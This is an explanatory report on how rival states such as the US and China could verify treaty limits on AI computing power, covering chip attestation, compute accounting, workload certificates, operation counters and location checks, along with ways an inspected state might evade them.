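# Hardware for verifying limits on AI computing power between rival states

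## What would rival states be trying to verify, and why is it hard?

Verifying limits on AI computing power, or "compute", means that one state checks whether another is keeping to an agreed ceiling on the compute it uses for artificial intelligence. No two states have signed such an agreement, but researchers have spent several years on how the checking might work, mostly with the United States and China in mind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state that holds back alone may fall behind its rival, so neither is likely to hold back unless it can tell that the other is doing the same. The state being checked is the inspected state and the one checking is the inspecting state, though in a mutual agreement each country is both.

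### Chips, clusters and FLOP

AI models are trained and run on specialized processors called AI chips. Many are still called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs, and nearly all of that work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP. The two measures are easy to confuse, and a treaty could limit either.

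A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers wire thousands together into a cluster, whose chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another over fast cables. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) estimated that the leading models of its day were trained on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips.

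An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format most used for training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They also draw roughly 10 megawatts, based on the conversion in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is as much electricity as several thousand homes use.

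That bulk is a large part of why people propose limiting compute rather than algorithms or data. A trained model is a file and an algorithm can cross a border in somebody's head, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that large-scale AI work needs enough chips and power for outsiders to notice, that an authority can withhold hardware in a way it cannot withhold ideas, and that computing power is easy to measure. The supply chain is also very narrow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

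The claim that chips can be counted needs some qualification, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but the facilities it had located house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with treaty rights and support from intelligence services should be able to locate a much larger share.

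States would also have to lower a compute limit if better methods let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computing. Smaller facilities would then matter, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

### What there is to check

Suppose the agreement forbids any training run above a certain number of FLOP, and the inspected state lists its data centres and the large jobs it ran in them. Baker and colleagues divide the questions a verifier must then answer into those about declared computing and those about undeclared computing. A treaty needs answers to both.

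The inspecting state wants to know whether each declared job happened as described, and whether a job of that description is within the rules. It also needs to know what else the listed data centres were doing. A centre that reports a month of permitted work might have finished it in three weeks and spent the fourth on something else. Finally, the inspecting state needs to find any undeclared chips, which could be in a hidden building or scattered over many small sites. Even a perfect monitoring device in every declared data centre would not detect those. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring, and less on new chips escaping monitoring or old ones staying hidden.

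Researchers disagree about how closely verifiers must inspect declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites correction, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP are too coarse. It considers rules that go well beyond a compute cap, including registering every model, approving models before use (even internal use), and banning certain applications, such as covert influence campaigns. To verify these rules, it calls for evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model. A cap on training compute alone would probably require less detail, but perhaps not much less, because the same chips can train new models or serve finished ones to customers, and a total count of operations does not distinguish the two.

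### Keys, commitments and seals

Most proposals for checking use a few ideas from computer security.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or what it has run. The chip contains a secret number, the private key, and the manufacturer vouches for a matching public key. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. Typically, the checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the random number together, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. If an attacker has copied the key out of the chip, a laptop can produce signatures that the checker cannot distinguish from the chip's.

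Attestation therefore depends on the part of the chip that holds the key, called the root of trust. It usually contains the key and a little start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. When the chip powers on, this code checks the next piece of software before running it, that software checks the piece after it, and so on up to the programs that do the AI work. Nothing on the chip checks the root itself, so if it has a flaw, or if somebody secretly altered it at the factory, no attestation from the chip can be trusted.

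A cryptographic commitment fixes the content of some data without revealing it. The owner runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, and hands over only the string. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and no computer can feasibly find a second file with the same string. If the data could take only a few values, the owner first mixes in a random number so that the other side can't hash every possible value and look for a match. In the working draft's design, the inspected state keeps its confidential records and the inspecting state receives signed hashes of them as the work happens. Months later, the inspecting state can pick some hashes at random and demand to examine the matching records in a secure room. The inspected state can no longer replace them with more innocent-looking ones. But it could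 have committed to false records from the start, so someone still has to check that the hashed records match what the machines did.

Physical protection can be tamper-resistant or tamper-evident, and people often confuse the two. A tamper-resistant object is hard to alter, like a bank safe. A tamper-evident object may be easy to alter, but altering it leaves signs that an inspector can find, as with the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A chip enclosure might resist tampering with a mesh of fine wires that erases the key when a drill cuts through it. A seal with a random pattern meant to be impossible to copy gives evidence of tampering, provided that an inspector checks it and the attacker has not learned to forge the pattern. According to the working draft, seals are a helpful extra, but it is doubtful that anyone will soon be able to guarantee them against a highly capable opponent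 whose full abilities are unknown. The draft therefore also calls for cameras, sensors or guards around the equipment for as long as it runs.

### The opponent

All of these tools have ordinary commercial uses. The treaty case is hard because the parties are rival states, so the working draft assumes the worst of both.

On this assumption, the inspected state and all its companies act as one. A data-centre operator will not report its own government, and a chip designer will give the government its blueprints when asked. The inspected state owns the chips, the building around them and the power supply. It may also have designed the chips, in which case it built the root of trust and could have kept copies of the keys. It can buy or build replicas of the whole monitoring system, practise attacking them in secret for as long as it likes with any laboratory equipment a state can afford, and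 then use only the attacks that worked every time.

The inspecting state may also be colluding with its companies, and it may want access to the data centre to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the code or the training data. Any monitoring device it brings into the building could be used for spying. The inspected state therefore has good reason to refuse the equipment that the inspecting state would find most convincing.

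The two sides have no component or referee that both accept, which is the usual way out of such a stand-off. The draft counts any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made it domestically. A third country's chip is no better, since either side may suspect the other of having compromised the supplier.

Ordinary cloud security assumes much less hostile conditions. Its most advanced form, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it and attests to the software that handles the data. A bank, for example, can then rent machines without having to trust the cloud company's staff. But the bank still trusts the chip's manufacturer and assumes that nobody will take the chip to a laboratory for a year. The cloud company would also risk its reputation and legal action if it cheated. Under a treaty, the machine's owner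 is the party suspected of cheating, the manufacturer may be helping it, and no court has power over either. According to the working draft, states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

Proposals for domestic regulation have the same problem when applied between rival states. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud companies verify what their customers do and act against violations. This is sensible when a government regulates its own industry, but between rivals it would mean relying on a state's own companies to inspect it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes there is no chip that both sides trust, so it proposes monitoring the cable that connects the cluster to the outside world.

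The inspecting state has an advantage, because a state that cheats but wants to stay in the agreement has to stay hidden. The draft borrows a result from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell on opponents of this kind: cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Random checks can raise that chance quickly. If inspectors examine one job in a hundred, and 300 of the recorded jobs break the rules, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 300. The cheating state also can't switch the monitors off, because the missing records would expose it, so it has to keep them producing plausible records.

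The 95 per cent figure holds only if the violations are in the records and the examination recognises them, and a state that has rehearsed on replicas will be working to prevent both. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the cause could be fraud, a software bug, or a stray cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. If the inspected state can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, detection will have little effect, but if the inspecting state treats every mismatch as a breach, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement. The draft calls for both sides to agree beforehand on how they would investigate, but leaves the procedure as an open question.

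### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about verifying limits on computing power. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Nobody had made clear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the time, Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

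Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, about guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in major military decisions, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, described as about the lowest bar for cooperation she could imagine.

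Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, though, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's remark that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would be examining Chinese chips that contain a Chinese root of trust.

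In late July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, neither government has published a proposed limit on computing power, in FLOP or in chips, so researchers have had to pick a figure themselves or, like Koopmanschap and Barten, leave it open.

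## Which quantities would have to be measured?

Limits based on computing power already exist in domestic law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and had network links above 100 gigabits per second. Both rules depend on companies reporting their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

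Rival states would have to measure for themselves, and what they measure depends on how they word the limit.

### From the wording to the measurements

The table covers five kinds of limit a treaty could contain. A "fingerprint" here is a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, so two copies of the same model have the same fingerprint.

| Limit | What inspectors must measure | What stays unknown if a measurement is missing |
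|---|---|---|
| AI chips held | Number, identity, type and location of chips | Without identities, inspectors can't match chips to factory records. Without locations, chips can move to a hidden site after the count. |
| Operations per training run | Operations done, time switched on, model fingerprint before and after each job | Without switched-on time, there may be unreported jobs. Without fingerprints, one long run can pass for several short ones. |
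| Cluster size or interconnection | Chips per cluster, location, data exchanged between clusters | Without the data exchanged, several permitted clusters may be working as one. |
| Training, as opposed to use | Operations done, data exchanged, whether each job changed a model | A count of operations alone doesn't show which activity it was. |
| Only approved models may run | Model fingerprint for every job, time switched on | Without fingerprints, a state can swap in another model. Without switched-on time, it can run one between the recorded jobs. |

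A cap on operations per run needs a definition of a run. Ansari describes four loopholes that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos found in such caps. A developer can train an existing model further in a second run that stays below the cap, train a small model on a large one's outputs so that it picks up the large one's abilities, or train a small model and then enlarge it. Inspectors could catch these three if they had a record of the models and data that each run started from, and if the treaty's cap applied to the total compute across the whole chain of runs. The fourth loophole is to use more compute when the model answers questions, which can also make it more capable but isn't covered by any cap on training.

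Another problem with a rule that treats training and use differently is telling the two apart. Classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think a state could accept 20 per cent slower training if that made it look like ordinary use.

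Scher and Thiergart prefer to restrict the network connections between chips. They would group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones to everything outside. Chips that train a model together must keep sharing gradients, which are corrections to the model's numbers, or parameters. If a model has 500 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, every exchange between pods would involve about a terabyte. That takes 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, while a training step normally takes seconds. A pod could still serve users, because answering questions mostly means sending out text, which needs far less capacity. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment and would never see the code. However, a limit this tight could also block permitted work with images or video.

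### Four claims to check

Whatever the limit, the inspecting state has to assess all of the other side's computing, declared and undeclared. Baker and colleagues divide this into four claims: the declared jobs are real, they are within the rules, the known data centres ran no other large jobs, and the inspected state has no large stock of hidden chips. If all four are true, that state can't have broken the rules on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. The first two claims are separate because a declaration can be honest and still describe a violation. For example, a state might openly list a training job and hope nobody notices the banned biological data in it.

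A state that cheats will falsify whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, their chance of catching a state that knows these odds is about 20 per cent. A state can also split the work between a hidden site and unrecorded hours at a declared one, so that small violations add up. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this, such as testing each claim against half the amount of computing that would matter overall.

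Verifying a cap on the number of chips held depends mostly on finding hidden chips, which is largely a job for inspectors and intelligence services. Verifying a rule that only approved models may run requires checking all four claims.

### The accounting sum

To check that known data centres did nothing extra, inspectors can estimate how much computing the chips did and subtract the jobs they have confirmed. The estimate is a single multiplication:

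total FLOP = number of chips × top speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

If the confirmed jobs account for 95 per cent of this total, the unexplained 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold. It is also what 5,000 of the chips would produce if they spent all 90 days on secret work.

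That result holds if the inspectors' assumptions are right. The next table keeps the confirmed jobs at 2.95 × 10^26 FLOP and varies what the chips could really do.

| True conditions | True total (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Chips 10 per cent faster than declared | 3.4 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation of 50 per cent | 3.9 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
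| Both | 4.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The estimate of missing computing is a small difference between two large numbers, so each 1 per cent error in the total changes the estimate by about 20 per cent. Two fairly modest errors together can hide eight times as much computing as the inspectors think they are missing.

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. They suggest counting the hours that chips were switched on and comparing the total with the hours the declared work would have taken at the best achievable utilisation. This guards against cheating but can cast suspicion on an honest state. If the best is 50 per cent and the state ran everything at 40, a fifth of its chip-hours will look unexplained even though it declared every job. Baker and colleagues propose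 that the inspecting state use a realistic estimate of the best utilisation and perhaps help the other state reach it, though helping a rival run its AI chips more efficiently may be unpopular with the inspecting state's public.

The chip's top speed is easier to establish. Inspectors can't rely on the manufacturer's data sheet, but they can compare the chip with one they know or take a sample apart layer by layer and scan it.

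The treaty also has to define what counts as an operation. During training, developers often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again later, because fetching them from memory would take longer. The chip therefore does more operations than the training requires, and a state could pass off secret work as recalculation unless the two sides cap the ratio of operations performed to operations required.

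A limit in FLOP also has to specify which number format it counts, or how to convert between formats, because a chip's speed depends on the format. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while older chips did it about twice as fast.

Finally, some chips really are idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which 7 per cent of a company's computing power consists of spares, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use. Inspectors need evidence that these chips were off, such as power meter readings, because 7 per cent is more than the entire remainder in the earlier example.

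### Are totals enough?

Dean and Larsen think an auditor could learn a lot from totals. They wrote their proposal for AI companies that want to prove they are slowing down, so it assumes an auditor with far more access than a rival state would get. Each company would log its jobs, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-hours, and regularly publish the share that goes to each activity. In their example, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66 per cent of the total to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar reporting and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures.

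Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. They don't think the basic version would withstand that pressure. An error of 6 per cent hardly matters when checking whether a share fell from 66 to 20 per cent. In the 100,000-chip example, though, it comes to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which could hide an entire training run above the EU's threshold. The amount grows with the number of chips, reaching 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP every 90 days for a state with a million.

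*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* requires evidence about each job because a state could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose without changing any of the totals. The draft starts from this harder case and argues that a system able to catch such misuse could also catch unapproved models and covert training, though it asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

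The objection to checking individual jobs is that it usually requires examining code and weights, even if only inside a protected system. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may come to guard both as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons, so they favor pods, which require no access to code.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to, since Dean and Larsen's totals come from a log that lists the user, the chip type and often the model for each job. Totals are probably enough to verify a cap on chips or to detect a large shift in how a country uses them. Verifying a cap on single training runs requires evidence about individual jobs once the amount of unexplained computing is as large as a forbidden run. A rule about approved models requires that evidence from the start.

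### Does computing power still track capability?

Verifying limits on compute is worthwhile only if they limit what AI can do, and recent figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cast some doubt on that. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some that advanced the state of the art, and some took considerably less. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June. The 100,000 chips in the example would take 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP and under three days to do 10^25.

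BackslashN, who started the forum thread, called this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. One of them, Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if far smaller clusters are enough. Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, one of the strongest, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods have cut the requirement to about a third. By that estimate, training it again would still take 10^26 FLOP, so a cap could still work against the most dangerous models if they continue to need the most compute.

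Training also has stages, and a limit may cover only some of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses a proposal to set limits by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A cap in FLOP that counted only pretraining would have the same effect.

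Compute still matters. McCandlish called it an important foundation of AI research, and Anthropic is buying much more of it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If single training runs remain fairly small, much of that spending must be going to experiments and to serving customers. A limit on a country's total chips, or on the share it uses for research, would affect those experiments, but a cap on each run would not restrict most of them.

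### Training spread over many sites

Limits on cluster size and on cables rest on the assumption that training needs fast connections, and researchers are working to remove that need. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging corrections with the others. In the pod example, an exchange took 17 minutes, which is far too long to repeat after every step. But if a step takes five seconds and the pods exchange corrections only once every 500 steps, they lose 17 minutes for every 42 minutes of work, which a determined state could accept. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, but they show that distance alone doesn't prevent joint training.

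Without an agreement, developers prefer a few huge data centres because they are efficient. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking a ban on large training runs would instead spread the work over many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. One such site could do 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. They wrote their report at MIRI, whose *Summary* of it suggests designing chips that can run models but not train them. The chips now sold for running models would probably be bad at training, but a determined state might still train models on them.

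### Limits that can change

Any compute threshold written into a treaty will go out of date, and people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the largest training runs have grown so quickly. Anthropic wants US regulators to lower theirs from 10^26 to 10^25 because efficient models now fall below it. If a treaty is meant to keep a particular capability out of reach, its limit has to fall as models become more efficient.

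Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep limiting the same capability, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The 5 per cent remainder in the accounting example, which looked tolerable under the original cap, would then be larger than the biggest permitted run, so inspectors would need better measurements to provide the same assurance.

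Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against what those systems can do. If the defences take longer to prepare, states could also limit chip production, and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms.

It is safer for the hardware to record basic quantities and for software to apply the current limit than to build the limit permanently into the chip. New chips take years to design and years more to replace the old ones, so a fixed limit would be out of date before most of the chips were in use. The limit in software should change only when both states sign the change. Scher and Thiergart want the guarantee processor, a separate security chip that monitors the AI chip, to work this way, with an international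 authority able to change its rules.

A software update can quickly lower a threshold, but it can't recover details that the devices never recorded. If the devices count only total operations and the states later agree to ban certain models, the old records will be useless for checking the new rule, and the devices may need replacing. This is probably the best argument for the draft's detailed records, even if the first treaty limits only FLOP.

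## What can an AI chip report about itself?

The chip that does the computing is the most direct source of the records a treaty needs. If nobody has copied its secret keys or hidden a flaw in its design, it could report which software it is running, which jobs it has done, how many operations they took and roughly where it is. Chips on sale today can do some of this, because cloud customers want proof that their data is safe and US officials want to know where exported chips end up.

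### Which software is running

Secure boot is the chain of start-up checks that begins at the root of trust. The chip normally accepts only system software (its firmware and operating system) that the manufacturer has signed. Under a treaty, that software would also do the monitoring, so the inspecting state could not let the manufacturer change it alone. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's signing key and having the verifier approve software instead. The chip must also reject old versions, because the inspected state could otherwise reload one that has a known flaw but a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that some chips already prevent this by keeping a version number in protected memory and rejecting anything older.

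Attestation lets the inspecting state check remotely what software a chip has loaded. Before the chip goes into service, the two states record its identity and public key in a register. During start-up, the chip hashes each piece of software and combines it with the previous result, so the final value depends on every piece and their order. The inspecting state then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed reply containing that number and the final value. The inspecting state checks the signature against the register and compares the final value with the one the approved software should produce.

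The manufacturer usually supplies both the register of keys and the expected value, but a rival state would not accept either one. Petrie and Aarne propose that each state monitoring the chips' manufacture publish its own register, so that anyone can compare them. To get the expected value, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states jointly simulate a compliant chip starting up, inside a system that hides the inspected state's code.

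Much of the hardware for this exists. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture, and says the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. An Nvidia service checks the chip's signed evidence before a customer sends it anything secret. On Blackwell servers, confidential computing can cover up to eight chips, with encryption on the links between them. A leading training run uses thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to combine evidence from many servers. Older chips are more of a problem. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, includes attestation for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Baker and colleagues note that Huawei has also built or announced a version of confidential computing.

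A valid answer shows that the chip had loaded the approved software when the question arrived. The operator could restart it an hour later with different software, do secret work and switch back before the next question. Asking at random times, with a short deadline for answers, makes this riskier, but it may be impossible in a data centre cut off from outside networks for security. Baker and colleagues also suggest a counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved software and can never go down. That counter would probably have to be built into new chips.

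### Which jobs have run

A verifier who knows that a chip runs approved system software still doesn't know what its owner used it for. Baker and colleagues therefore outline workload certificates, which are signed statements that particular code and data produced a particular model or output.

The process starts when the operator loads a job and declares whether the job trains a model or runs a finished one, and which parts of memory or which network packets will contain the weights, the training data and the users' data. The operator doesn't need to declare the code separately, because the system software can monitor the code as it loads.

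The system software then compares the declaration with what the code does. It has to check activity inside the cluster as well as the final output file, because a state could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output. During training, for example, a block of memory that isn't used when the chips share gradients is unlikely to contain the weights.

The software can also check whether the job follows the rules, perhaps by running a safety test on the model. If the inspecting state wants to keep its test questions secret, the test can run under confidential computing and return only a pass or a fail. Alternatively, the chip can sign a log of what happened, to be examined later on a small group of computers that both sides have secured.

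Limited versions exist, including one from the company EQTY Lab that Petrie and Aarne describe. In it, the security keys of the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that the logs match the signatures. However, nothing forces the operator to use this software, and a job run without it leaves no certificate.

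A state could also make a certificate and then delete it. Baker and colleagues offer several ways to prevent this. The simplest is to keep a count of certificates in storage that only the system software can change, such as a row of fuses that nobody can restore once the chip blows them. If the count was 4,112 at the last inspection and is 4,190 now, the inspected state must produce 78 certificates. Another method keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspecting state gives the chip a password at start-up, and if the chip can still return it months later, the memory has had power throughout. The certificates could also list the chip-hours each job took, which should add up to the hours that all the known chips were running. Finally, the chip could slow down if it gets no receipt for its certificates, which is a form of offline licence.

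These methods rely on every chip in the cluster taking part. A state could mix in chips that lack the certificate software, and these would exchange data with the others but record nothing. To prevent this, each compliant chip could require proof that its neighbours run the same software before sending them anything, then encrypt the connection so that nobody can substitute another chip.

Current chips have the keys and secure boot that certificates need, but they may lack a suitable protected counter. Software is the harder problem. According to Baker and colleagues, there is still no reliable way to identify a job's weights and data when the operator is trying to disguise them.

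### How many operations the jobs took

Chips already count much of what they do. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to and from other chips. Nvidia added them to help programmers debug and improve performance, and firmware can access them. A signature on the reading proves that the number came from that chip, but if someone has tampered with the counter, the chip will sign the wrong number. Ansari considers these counters adequate for domestic rules on cooperative companies, but the weakest option against a hostile operator.

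*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify. Multiplying the number of cycles by the most operations the chip can do in one cycle gives an upper limit on total operations, but the uncertainty about utilisation remains. Also counting memory transfers and traffic between chips can help distinguish training from use, and it makes cheating harder because any false figures would have to agree with one another.

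The alternative is to have a separate guarantee processor do the counting. It is easier to protect than counters scattered through a large commercial processor, but all the data may have to pass through it. Ansari found no published work on how much that would slow the chip down. Another proposal would spread thousands of small metering circuits across the AI chip as part of a system of embedded off-switches. Ansari says all purpose-built metering still needs research and development.

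Even with perfect counters, adding up the operations in a training run is hard because the chips keep passing results back and forth. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and returns it with the label "3,000". If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, even though the two chips did only 3,000 in total.

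Their solution is for every message to carry a list of the chips that contributed, with a separate total of operations for each. The receiver adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher total for any chip already there. Adding up the list then gives the number of operations used to produce a finished model. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list of a million chips would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally send one another.

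A state might try to restart the count by taking a model out of the cluster at the cap and bringing it back disguised as training data for a "new" run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose recording the hash and size of everything that enters the cluster. An auditor would have to confirm that the data is genuine or that data with the same hash existed some months earlier. They estimate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a state would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP this way. Small amounts of data could enter without this check as long as the devices kept a running total.

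The method misses work if the chip never sends the results to another chip. For instance, Petrie and Aarne note that a developer trying to generate examples of reasoning may produce many failed attempts and throw them away. That could matter for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into trying out answers.

### Where the chip is

A chip can give evidence of its location by answering quickly. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

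maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within one millisecond places the responder within about 100 km. Signals travel faster through air, so if the operator might be using a radio link, the safe figure is 150 km. Each extra millisecond of delay in the network or the chip adds 100 km to the estimated distance. Several landmarks in different places can narrow down the area.

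The limit set by the speed of light is reliable, but internet location services often assume typical network delays instead, to place devices more precisely. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a state could exploit this by using a private fibre line that avoids the usual detours and congestion to make a distant chip look closer than it is. The state could also interfere with the landmarks' clocks. The test locates whatever device holds the key, so a computer with a copied key can answer from beside the landmark while the chip works elsewhere.

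Nvidia has built a commercial version of location verification. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that it would estimate which country a chip is in from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* added that the feature relies on the chips' confidential computing and would be optional. Nvidia likewise said customers could choose whether to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. But at the end of November 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must now use the software to prove where the chips are.

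The Chip Security Act, still pending in Congress in mid-November, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

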